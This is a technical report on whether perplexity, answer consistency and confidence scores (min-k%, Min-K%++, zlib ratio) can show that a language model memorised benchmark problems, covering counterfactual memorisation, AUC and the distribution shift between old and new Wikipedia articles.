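# Whether Perplexity, Answer Consistency and Confidence Show That a Language Model Has Memorised Test Problems

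## What it means to have memorised a test problem, and how researchers can know

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Developers report benchmark scores as evidence of what their language models can do, but the scores are good evidence only if the problems were not in the model's training data. Often they were, because language models train on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where benchmark problems circulate with their solutions. Contamination is the presence of a test problem, or a reworded copy of it, in a model's training data. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, distinguish leaks of the question alone from leaks of the question with its answer. They also note that the training data of many models is secret, so an auditor can examine only the model's behaviour: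 how predictable the text of a problem is to the model, how similar its repeated answers are, and how confident it is.

MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, includes this one: how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power? The answer is 7, because n must divide 24, which has eight divisors, and 1 is excluded. Suppose a model answers 7, gives that answer a probability close to 1, and writes nearly the same solution on each of fifty attempts. It may be reproducing a web page, but a model that can count divisors might well write the same solution fifty times too, because the standard solution is so short.

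There is better evidence for this problem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, only the first 40 per cent of the question. The model supplied the rest word for word and then solved it. Given the same opening, Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, produced a different question. A mathematical version of the Qwen model completed 54.6 per cent of the questions in MATH-500 exactly from their first 60 per cent, but it completed none in a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench. That gap is hard to explain unless the MATH-500 questions were in the training data. The model may still have worked out the answer, 7, rather than remembered it, since a model can recall a question and then solve it. Singh (2026) makes the general point in *LeakScale* that even a verbatim response does not show whether the model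 was correct because of ability or earlier access.

### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of the word "Harry", which may lead to "Potter" or to "Truman", with probabilities that depend on what the model learned in training. Those probabilities stay fixed once training ends. A separate rule, called the decoding procedure, uses them to pick each token.

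Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same output. (In practice, as Lemley and Cooper point out, numerical precision and hardware can change which token ranks first.) Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs can differ. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much they differ. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 turns these into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

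A model writes a solution through many such draws, so small uncertainties compound. If each token of a 100-token solution has probability 0.99, a sample at temperature 1 reproduces the whole solution only about 37 per cent of the time, while greedy decoding would reproduce it every time. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in small models that they trained from scratch on text containing many copies of the MATH test set, the larger collection of competition problems. With 316 copies in the training data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45 per cent on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by about 100 per cent on solutions of 400 tokens. Whether a memorised solution appears in the output therefore depends partly on how the auditor samples.

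### Contamination, memorisation and ability

Experiments have shown that three easily confused claims about a model and a problem are distinct: that the problem was in the training data, that the model memorised it, and that the model can solve it. In this report, a model has memorised a problem if it behaves differently on that problem than it would have without training on it.

A model can train on a problem and later answer it no more accurately than problems it has never seen. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into one stretch of a small model's training, some of them 144 times. Soon afterwards, the model did clearly better on those questions than on held-out ones. They then trained it on fresh text, five times the "Chinchilla" allotment (a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter),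 and the advantage in accuracy disappeared. A replication in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found the same decay, but 144 repetitions still left a statistically significant effect. It is therefore somewhat uncertain how completely models forget problems at the highest numbers of repetitions.

*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) seems to describe another such case. Sela fine-tuned (further trained) a model of 410 million parameters on data that included ten copies of each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Sela used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here about 0.2 per cent of the model's size. The model still gave varied answers to those problems, and Sela describes it as contaminated without having memorised. Yet Sela could distinguish the ten-copy problems from unseen ones with 78 per cent accuracy using perplexity, a measure of how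 predictable a text is to a model, so training on those problems had evidently changed how the model handled them. By the definition above, that is memorisation, though too weak to fix the wording of an answer.

Memorisation without ability is easier to produce. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, scores on the MATH test set rose sharply towards the maximum once the training text held about 100 copies of it. When the researchers changed only the wording or only the numbers in the problems, accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.04 per cent. These models had at most 344 million parameters and almost no mathematical skill to start with, so the result shows that memorisation alone can produce a high score. A large model with real skill might perform quite differently on the reworded versions.

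Memorising questions in one format can also make a model less accurate on them in another. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous references, into training text in multiple-choice form. When they later posed the same questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences, accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies increased.

To measure a model's ability without exposure, researchers need problems that cannot have been in its training data. Wu and colleagues wrote a program to generate random arithmetic expressions and created all of them after Qwen2.5 was released. Accuracy declined steadily as the expressions grew longer, as one would expect from a model that works out the answers and sometimes makes mistakes.

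Contamination elsewhere in a benchmark can make an item easier for a model that has not memorised that item. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned a model on copies of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short narratives. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen. Accuracy did not rise on a related benchmark, but this comparison is weak because the model scored near chance on it throughout.

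Researchers who audit a model's outputs can detect only memorisation, and must infer from it that the model saw the problem in training. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) state in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* that if a model behaves identically on seen and unseen problems under a given probe, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test built on that probe add up to 1, which is no better than guessing.

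### The counterfactual definition

The definition of memorisation above contains a comparison with a model that does not exist: the same model, trained without the problem. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a formula, adapting earlier work by Vitaly Feldman on classifiers. For a text x and a measure of performance M,

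mem(x) = average M(x) over models trained with x − average M(x) over models trained without x.

The averages cover many random choices of the other training data and the randomness of training itself. For a test problem, M can be the probability of a correct answer. Suppose a model answers each of two problems correctly with probability 0.95. Without training on it, the model would have answered the first correctly with probability 0.90 and the second with probability 0.10, so the memorisation scores are 0.05 and 0.85. An auditor who has only the finished model sees 0.95 for both problems, which is the central difficulty in inferring memorisation from confidence or consistency.

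Zhang and colleagues measured the quantity using the share of tokens predicted correctly as M. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents, so any given document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from roughly 300. Easy texts tended to score low because models predicted them well whether or not they had trained on them. The hardest texts also scored low, since even the models that had trained on them failed to learn them. Texts with many near-duplicates scored low too. If a benchmark problem appears on fifty websites, removing one copy changes little, so the formula gives a score near zero even though the model may have memorised the problem. To avoid this error, the models trained "without x" must have seen no copy of x.

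Nobody is going to train a commercial model hundreds of times to measure memorisation. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) explains that any one finished model either trained on a text or did not, so researchers cannot observe, even in principle, how it would have behaved in the other case. They can instead estimate an average over many texts. *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models are enough for an unbiased estimate if the texts each one trains on are assigned at random, although an estimate for a single text from a single pair can still be very noisy.

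Singh applied the two-model idea to test scores. The test consisted of 2,048 multiple-choice programming tasks, each with four options and a correct choice that depended on an arbitrary private fact. One fine-tuned copy of a model received the facts for half the tasks and a second copy received the facts for the other half, so every task had an exposed and an unexposed result. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models and two kinds of task. Because nobody could derive the private facts, unexposed accuracy was at the guessing rate of 25 per cent. This makes the effect of exposure easier to isolate, but it leaves out a difficulty of real audits, where a model might have solved the problem without having seen it.

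### Where known cases come from

To test whether a detection method works, researchers need members (texts known to have been in the training data) and non-members (texts known to have been absent). They get these texts in three ways.

The most direct way to know that a model has seen test problems is to train it on them, usually by fine-tuning an existing model, which takes little compute. But the result depends on how the fine-tuning is done. Sela tested a detector that relies on near-identical answers, always with ten copies of each GSM8K problem and three passes over the data. It scored 51 per cent, about chance, when LoRA trained few weights, 92 per cent when LoRA trained more, and 96 per cent when every weight could change. Fine-tuning also puts the test problems at the very end of training, when they are remembered best. Wei and colleagues found that the final model had no memory of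 texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, but remembered texts inserted in the last quarter better than texts spread throughout. To avoid overstating the effect, *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) mixed five copies of two test sets into the early part of a further 25 billion tokens of general training.

The cleanest design is to train a model from scratch and insert texts into its training data at random. Wei and colleagues did this with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, randomly choosing how many times each text appeared, from 0 to 256. The texts a model saw in training therefore differ only by chance from those it didn't see. The remaining doubt is whether the results hold at larger scale, since their longest runs used 500 billion tokens and Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion.

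**Open training data.** A few developers publish everything their models trained on. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, knew of only two model families, OLMo and Pythia, whose training data was both fully open and indexed for search. An auditor can look a problem up there, but a problem whose exact words are missing is not necessarily a non-member, because the data may contain an equivalent one. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the data of Olmo 3 for items whose solution would also solve a test problem. They found at least one for 76 per cent of the problems tested from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, and for all of those tested from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of the matching pairs. MBPP therefore has almost no non-members,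 though some of the matches are unavoidable, because an exercise such as flattening a nested list will turn up in any large body of code.

When a model's training data is secret, researchers often treat texts from before its training cut-off as members of that data and later texts as non-members. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes one such dataset, WikiMIA, which uses Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and after 2023. Both labels are guesses, because an old text may never have entered the training data and a later one may have. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) notes that OpenAI, among others, acknowledges that its data may include material from after the official cut-off.

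Worse, old and new texts differ in ways unrelated to training, a problem known as distribution shift. *SoK* (2024), a critical review of this research, tested a classifier that only counts words, without consulting the language model. The classifier told "members" from "non-members" significantly better than chance on the datasets the reviewers could obtain, and the words it relied on most were mainly years. A detector that does well on such data may therefore be picking up when a text was written rather than whether the model was trained on it.

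### Error rates and AUC

A detection method usually gives each problem a score, and the auditor flags every problem that scores above some threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members (problems in the training data) that the auditor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members flagged by mistake. Suppose four members score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four non-members score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the auditor flags three members and one non-member, so the true-positive rate is 75% and the false-positive rate is 25%.

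| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Lowering the threshold catches more members but also wrongly flags more non-members. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises this trade-off without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The example has 16 such pairs, and the member scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Perfect separation gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) uses this 0.5 baseline to check the data. A method with no access to the model should score 0.5, and if it scores higher, the two groups differ in some way other than whether the model was trained on them.

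Two detectors with the same AUC can differ greatly in usefulness. One may identify a few members with no false alarms, while the other ranks members only slightly above non-members across the whole set. Weak evidence from single problems can also add up to a clear result for a benchmark with thousands of them, which is why Shihab and colleagues treat the AUC and the power of a benchmark-wide audit as answers to different questions. An AUC also applies only to the amount of exposure at which it was measured. In the models of Wei and colleagues, it rose with the number of copies inserted, so a figure obtained on texts that a model saw 256 times is a poor guide to a test problem that it saw once.

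## Perplexity and min-k%: scoring how probable a text is

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the text it trains on. An auditor can therefore score each test problem by the probability the model assigns to its tokens, and suspect that the most probable problems were in the training data. But models also assign high probability to a lot of text they were not trained on. Researchers have proposed several scores, which differ mainly in how they allow for this.

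### Perplexity

To compute perplexity, the auditor feeds a finished text to the model and records the probability that the model gave each token before reading it. The model writes nothing itself. For a text x with tokens x₁ to xₙ,

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where the sum runs over all n tokens and the logarithm is natural. If every token has probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as though the model were choosing evenly between two options at each step. The minimum is 1, for a text that the model predicts with certainty.

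Language models are trained by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting their weights to make the training text as probable as possible. Training minimises the average negative log-probability per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so a training step on a problem lowers that problem's perplexity almost by definition. The step acts most strongly on the tokens that the model predicted worst. The gradient on the correct token's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is proportional in size to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.10 for a token with probability 0.9.

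Training on other texts also lowers the problem's perplexity. A model that has read thousands of word problems about trains and ticket prices will predict a new one fairly well. An auditor who measures a perplexity of 3 therefore cannot tell from that number alone how much, if at all, training on the problem itself lowered it.

Li (2023), in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, seems to have been the first to apply perplexity to benchmarks in this way, and recognised the problem: a benchmark's perplexity alone "tells us nothing". Li compared it with two baselines from the same source and of the same length. The "memorised" baseline consisted of texts that the model had probably trained on, and the "clean" baseline of texts written after its release. For three reading-comprehension benchmarks built on Wikipedia passages (SQuAD, QuAC and BoolQ), the first baseline was Wikipedia articles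 from the model's training period and the second was articles created in June and July 2023. A benchmark whose perplexity lay nearer the memorised baseline counted as memorised. (Li reports the average negative log-probability in base 2 and calls it perplexity. On that scale, a perplexity of 1.74 becomes 0.80.)

By this test, GPT-3 and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA had memorised all three benchmarks to some extent. But Li scored only the passages, because there were no new questions and answers to use as a clean baseline. The passages come from Wikipedia, and all four models trained on Wikipedia, so a model that had never seen a SQuAD question would give the same result. Li's test on XSum, a benchmark of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries, did include the summaries. In that test, the largest LLaMA had a lower perplexity on the benchmark than on the memorised baseline. The XSum articles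 may have appeared in the training data more often than the baseline articles, or they may be easier to predict, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*LatestEval* (2023) used the same contrast between old and new Wikipedia text, so distribution shift may have affected both studies.

### Min-k%

Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens in most texts are easy to predict. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the tokens that are hard to predict. They hypothesised that an unseen text will usually contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a text from the training data will contain fewer, because training has already raised the probabilities of such words. This fits how the training step works, since it adjusts the model most strongly for low-probability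 tokens.

To compute the score, the auditor takes the log-probability of each token, keeps the k per cent that are lowest, and averages them:

min-k%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the E least likely tokens.

The score is zero or negative, and a value closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data. Two invented ten-token texts show how the score can differ from perplexity.

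| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | nine at 0.9, one at 0.01 | ten at 0.574 |
| Perplexity | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| The two least likely tokens | 0.01 and 0.9 | 0.574 and 0.574 |
| Min-20% score | −2.36 | −0.56 |

Perplexity does not distinguish these texts. Min-20% ranks B as much more likely to be a member, because A contains one token to which the model gave a low probability. Whether this ranking is correct depends on where that token came from. Text A might be an unseen sentence made of stock phrases and one unusual name, or it might be a memorised problem with one number changed. In the second case, the exact text is a non-member but a near-copy of it was in the training data, and min-k% counts evidence of memorisation as evidence against it.

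The choice of k matters for the same reason. At k = 10, text A's score of −4.61 comes from a single token. At k = 100, the score is the negative logarithm of perplexity, and the two texts again score the same. Shi and colleagues chose 20 after trying five values, from 10 to 50, on held-out data with one LLaMA model. Most later users have kept that value. But Shi and colleagues used Wikipedia excerpts of 32 to 256 tokens, and 20 may not be best for a 40-token arithmetic problem, where it selects eight tokens.

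It also matters which way a contamination check applies its threshold. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used min-k% to argue that its new test data was largely absent from models' training data. As printed, its rule classifies a text as unseen when the score is above the threshold, whereas Shi and colleagues classify such a text as seen. This may be a slip in the write-up, but an auditor who followed the printed rule would clear the most predictable texts and flag the least predictable.

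*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out a more basic weakness of min-k%: it tends to flag unseen text made of common words. Such text has no improbable tokens, whether or not the model trained on it.

### Min-K%++

A token can have a low probability because the model gave a different token a high probability, or because many continuations were reasonable. After "Maria went to the shop and bought some", dozens of words are plausible, so even the most probable word may have a probability of only 0.02, and min-k% would count it as a surprise.

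To correct for this, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, compare each token with what the model considered likely at that position:

score(xᵢ) = (log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities over the vocabulary at position i, with each token weighted by its probability. The auditor then averages the lowest k per cent of these scores, as before. Because μᵢ is the negative of the entropy, the numerator measures how much less surprising the actual token was than expected under the model's own distribution.

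Zhang, Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a vocabulary of ten tokens in which the actual next token has probability 0.2. To fill in the example with numbers, suppose the other nine tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally. The actual token is then the most probable and scores 2.0. If instead another token has probability 0.7 and the other eight share 0.1, the actual token scores about −0.5. Perplexity and min-k% use only the 0.2, so they don't distinguish the two cases.

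Their theoretical argument starts from continuous data, such as the brightness of pixels. Building on an earlier proof by other researchers, they argue that maximum-likelihood training on such data flattens the slope of the log-likelihood at the training examples and makes the log-likelihood curve downwards around them. Training examples should then sit at or near small peaks, where a small change to any one coordinate lowers the likelihood. When they altered single pixels in an image-generating model's training images, the likelihood did fall. This is limited evidence, because they tested only training images, and unseen images may sit on similar peaks.

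Text has no small changes of this kind, because a token is one word or another with nothing in between. The method therefore uses a looser condition, that the actual token should be the most probable one or close to it. This is a reasonable analogy, but it does not follow from the theory. The condition can also hold for text the model has never seen, because a model that predicts well will often rank the right token first.

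Under Min-K%++, a token with probability 0.99 can score at most about 0.1, far below the 2.0 of the mild favourite in the example, because its log-probability is only slightly above the average expected at that position. A passage that a model recites with near-certainty therefore scores just above zero, so a higher score does not mean stronger memorisation. This may do little harm in practice, since the final score uses only the lowest-scoring tokens, and in unseen text those usually fall well below zero.

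*Perturb Your Data* (2025) accepts the argument from curvature but reports that the score does no better than chance when a model trains on 5 billion tokens. *Gap-K%* (2026) keeps the general idea and instead measures how far the probability of the actual token falls below that of the model's top choice.

### The zlib ratio

A second way to allow for easy text is to measure independently how easy it is. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) did this with zlib, a file-compression program. The paper had generated 200,000 samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and sorted them by perplexity to bring memorised passages to the top. This worked for some passages, including the full text of a common software licence. Most of the false alarms repeated a single phrase, such as "I love you. I love you."

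Zlib shortens a text by replacing repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrence and by giving frequent characters shorter codes. It compresses a repetitive text to almost nothing. The score is

zlib ratio(x) = log perplexity(x) / number of bits in the compressed text,

and a low value is suspicious, because it means that the language model found the text easy and the compressor did not. Suppose two passages of equal length both have a log-perplexity of 0.5. One repeats a phrase and compresses to 600 bits, while the other is a varied paragraph and compresses to 2,400. Their ratios are about 0.0008 and 0.0002, so the varied paragraph is the better candidate for memorisation.

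The zlib ratio worked well for its original purpose. Each score was used to choose 100 suspicious samples from text that GPT-2 had generated without a prompt. Inspection showed that 59 of the samples chosen by the zlib ratio were memorised, compared with 9 of those chosen by perplexity. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) still found the ratio the best of 15 scores that need no labelled examples, though its AUC was only 0.68.

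Zlib corrects for repetition but not for other things that make a text easy to predict. It doesn't use a model of English, so it compresses a proverb to about as many bits as a random sentence of the same length and letters, and the proverb's ratio stays low. The ratio also depends on length, because perplexity is an average per token while the compressed size is a total. Other things being equal, a longer text gets a lower ratio and looks more like a member. The GPT-2 samples were all 256 tokens long, which avoided this problem, but benchmark problems vary in length, so an auditor who compares them has to allow for the difference.

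A second language model can take the place of zlib. The same researchers divided GPT-2's log-perplexity by that of a smaller GPT-2, reasoning that the smaller model would predict ordinary English well but have less room to memorise rare passages. This method found more rare strings than zlib, which mostly found headlines, licences and other widely copied text. The researchers also compared each text's perplexity with that of its lower-case version. Lower-casing can greatly raise the perplexity of a passage that the model has memorised with particular capitals.

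### Which text the score measures

All of these formulas take a text as input, but researchers choose different texts for a test problem. Li scored the passage without the question. In an experiment on contaminated benchmarks, Shi and colleagues scored whole items, formatted exactly as they had inserted them into the training data. Shi and colleagues defined min-k% for a text that the auditor supplies, but Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *LNE-Blocking*, describe it as a score for the tokens that a model generates. Two papers can therefore report the "perplexity" of the same benchmark but base it on different texts.

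If the auditor scores the **question alone**, a low perplexity suggests that the model was exposed to the question's wording. The score depends little on skill at solving the problem, because predicting the next word of a question about the divisors of 24 does not require working out how many there are. That makes the question the best text to score when memorisation is hard to tell from ability. But its score cannot show whether the answer was also in the training data. It is a poor guide to fine-tuning on solutions, since developers often set up fine-tuning so that only the answer tokens count towards the training objective. It will also tend to miss training on reworded copies, whose tokens differ from those of the official question.

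Scoring the **reference answer**, with the question as context, reveals training on the published solution. But the score also depends on ability, since a model that can solve a problem will give a correct solution a higher probability than one that can't. This effect is strongest when the reference answer is only a final answer. If the answer to the MATH-500 problem about perfect powers is the single token "7" and the model gives it probability 0.95, the perplexity is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which is the model's confidence in another form. A long worked solution is better evidence, because the ability to count divisors doesn't make the reference solution's exact wording more probable than other correct wordings. However, memorising a different solution from a forum may not make the reference wording any more probable.

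When all the parts of a test problem are joined into **one formatted item**, the longest part dominates the average, so the score can be almost the same whether or not the answer has leaked. Take a BoolQ item of 150 tokens, consisting of a passage, a question and a one-word answer. If training on the item raises the probability of the answer from 0.5 to 0.99, the average log-probability rises by 0.683/150, and perplexity falls by less than 0.5%. Min-20% may not change at all, because a token with probability 0.5 will rarely be among the 30 least likely.

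Layout and surrounding words can also affect the score. Shi and colleagues knew the format in which their model had seen each item, but an auditor of a commercial model has to guess it. In the work on GPT-2, the model used greedy decoding and produced the first 25 digits of pi when given "3.14159", but the first 799 when given "pi is 3.14159". An auditor who scored the digits without the words "pi is" would have underestimated how well the model had memorised them.

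The auditor can also score the **model's own greedy answer**, which requires no reference text. Hou and colleagues compute the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each step and average it over the length of the answer to get the length-normalised entropy. In their experiments, this entropy fell as they trained a model more heavily on test items, while the answers grew closer to the reference solutions. They use it to decide how many of the answer's opening tokens to block, blocking more when the entropy is lower. At each blocked token the model must take its second choice, which they hope will make it solve the problem afresh.

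Scoring the model's own greedy answer can detect a memorised answer whose wording differs from the published one, and the auditor needs only the question. It cannot show whether the model trained on the problem, because a model can also be confident in its answer to an easy problem it has never seen. Every token in a greedy answer is the model's most probable choice, so the answer's perplexity will usually be lower than that of one written by someone else, and a threshold set on reference answers does not apply. Min-K%++ also loses most of its purpose, because it measures how probable each token is relative to the alternatives, and the most probable token can never score below zero.

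### Ordinary causes of low perplexity

Benchmarks contain a lot of fixed wording. A multiple-choice test repeats the same instructions and option labels around every question, and a programming test such as HumanEval gives each problem as a function header followed by a description. Suppose half of an item's tokens belong to such a template and have probability 0.99 each, while the other half have probability 0.3 each. The item's perplexity is 1.83, but without the template it would be 3.33, even though the problem is the same. Min-20% is −1.20 either way, because the least probable fifth of the tokens includes none from the template. This is an advantage of min-k%, provided that the template does not make up nearly the whole item.

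Repetition within a single text also lowers its perplexity. Once a word problem has named "Mr Henderson's orchard", the model can predict most of the phrase when it appears again, so a long problem that keeps mentioning its characters will have a lower perplexity than a short one. Sequences that follow a rule are also easy to predict, and GPT-2 gave a high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 in order. The zlib ratio corrects for exact repeats but not for counting, because every number is new.

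Common phrasing is harder to correct for. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) warns that common texts may have very low perplexity, which may make perplexity an unreliable sign that a text was in the training data. School mathematics is a plausible case because it uses a small vocabulary and familiar sentence patterns ("How many apples does she have left?"). A newly written problem in that style may contain no improbable words, so min-k% flags it along with the problems it imitates.

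Some problems quote a text that is widely available elsewhere, such as a speech, a theorem or an encyclopaedia entry, so the model may have memorised the passage without having seen the test. This could explain all of Li's result for SQuAD. Scoring the passage and the question separately partly solves the problem. Averaging over a whole item can also hide a memorised fragment surrounded by unfamiliar text. "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", which studied GPT-2, addresses this by taking the lowest perplexity over any stretch of 50 tokens. But that makes false alarms from quotations more likely, since a single famous paragraph is enough to produce a low score.

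Finally, a stronger model gives lower perplexity to nearly all competent text, because it is better at predicting text, which is what it was trained to do. *LatestEval* reports that perplexity on its benchmarks is considerably lower for the larger LLaMA models, and takes low perplexity as a sign of memorisation. Larger models do memorise more, but they also predict unseen text better, and comparing two models on a benchmark alone does not separate these effects. A model's perplexity on a benchmark is more informative when compared with the same model's perplexity on new problems of the same kind. Comparing raw perplexities across model families is even less reliable, because different models split text into different tokens, which changes the average per token.

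### What access the scores need

| Score | What the auditor needs from the model |
|---|---|
| Perplexity or min-k% of a supplied text | The log-probability of each token in the text |
| Zlib ratio | The same (the auditor runs zlib separately) |
| Min-K%++ | The probability of every token in the vocabulary, at each position in the text |
| Entropy of the greedy answer | The probability of every token in the vocabulary, at each step of the output |

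Zhang, Sun and colleagues call this grey-box access, meaning that the auditor sees the model's probabilities but not its weights. Shi and colleagues also need token probabilities but call their setting black-box, so someone who can only read a model's answers may be unable to use a "black-box" method.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get all of this. The program vLLM, which runs such models, has a setting that returns the log-probability of each token in the prompt, and *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*, a page on its forum, lists perplexity among the uses. The auditor has to check which tokens go into the average. In sample output from *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, a guide from the AI chip maker FuriosaAI, the word "system", which is part of the standard formatting around a conversation, has a log-probability of −11.96, or a probability of about 1 in 156,000. In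 a 50-token problem, min-20% averages ten tokens, and including this one would lower the score by more than a point.

Researchers used to be able to run the same analysis on closed models. In 2023, Li could score supplied texts under GPT-3, as could Shi and colleagues. By 2026 this had largely ended. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its main chat interface, describes log-probabilities for output tokens only, with at most 20 alternatives at each position. OpenAI still documents an older interface for plain text completion, but *Create completion* lists only three models for it, all several generations old.

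An auditor could try to rebuild the missing numbers by submitting a problem one token longer each time and looking for the true next token among the 20 alternatives, but this is unlikely to work well. A chat model tends to reply to the fragment instead of continuing it. Min-k% also depends on the tokens to which the model gives low probability, and these will often be missing from a list of 20. Min-K%++ would need probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary too.

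Even output probabilities are becoming harder to get. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support them. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports getting them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. On Google's forum, a user reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, but that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. These are individual reports, and companies can change such settings at any time.

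If a provider still supplies output probabilities, they cover only the model's own answer, where memorisation is hardest to tell from skill. Otherwise, an outside auditor has to work from the answers alone.

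## How probability scores perform when the training data are known

These scores did well in their first tests. Shi and colleagues tested min-k% on WikiMIA, their benchmark of old and new Wikipedia articles, and found that its AUC was 7.4 per cent higher than that of the strongest earlier method. *SoK* reports an AUC of 0.74 for LLaMA-30B on WikiMIA and 0.88 for GPT-3 on BookMIA, a similar collection of book excerpts. By September 2024, other researchers had published at least ten new detection methods tested on these collections or on others built the same way.

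### Old articles against new ones

The word-counting classifier in *SoK*, which uses no language model, shows how much WikiMIA's gap in dates matters. It was a random forest (a vote among 500 small decision trees), and its only inputs were counts of the words found in at least 5 per cent of the texts. After training on 80 per cent of the excerpts, it sorted the rest with an AUC of 0.988 for excerpts of 32 tokens and 0.994 for excerpts of 128. Years help so much to separate the excerpts because WikiMIA draws on articles about events, which nearly always mention a date. A score of 0.74 on the same excerpts is therefore no evidence that a method can recognise training data, although this does not prove that min-k% also relied on dates.

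Matching the dates does not always solve the problem. For one collection of out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, the researchers chose members and non-members first published in similar years, between 1850 and 1910. The word counter still reached an AUC of 0.997, because the standard text that Project Gutenberg adds at the start and end of each book had changed over time. Its AUC was 0.89 after the first and last tenth of every book were removed. In BookMIA, where it scored 0.94, one clue was whether a book used "didn't" or "did not". It did worst on a set of scientific abstracts, which rarely contain dates, but still scored about 0.60 because the topics had changed.

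### Members and non-members from the same period

The Pile, a large public text collection, allows a fairer test. Its creators set aside a random test portion before anyone trained on the rest, so the two portions cover the same sources and years. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) scored texts from both portions using Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. Almost every AUC was below 0.6, and most were close to 0.5.

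They then kept the Wikipedia members, which date from before March 2020, and replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards. The AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model rose sharply:

| Score | Non-members from the Pile's test portion | Non-members from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-k% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Zlib ratio | 0.524 | 0.607 |
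| Difference from a second model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

Both columns used the same model and training data, so the whole improvement came from the choice of non-members. The newer articles also shared less wording with the training data. On average, 13.9 per cent of their seven-word sequences appeared in it, compared with roughly a third for the Wikipedia articles in the test portion.

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) confirmed that min-k% fell from an AUC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA to about 0.5 on Wikipedia text from the Pile's own training and held-out portions. They then kept WikiMIA's newer articles as non-members but replaced the members with held-out Wikipedia text from the Pile. Pythia had trained on neither group, so a membership test should have scored 0.5. Min-k% scored 0.7, the same as on the original benchmark.

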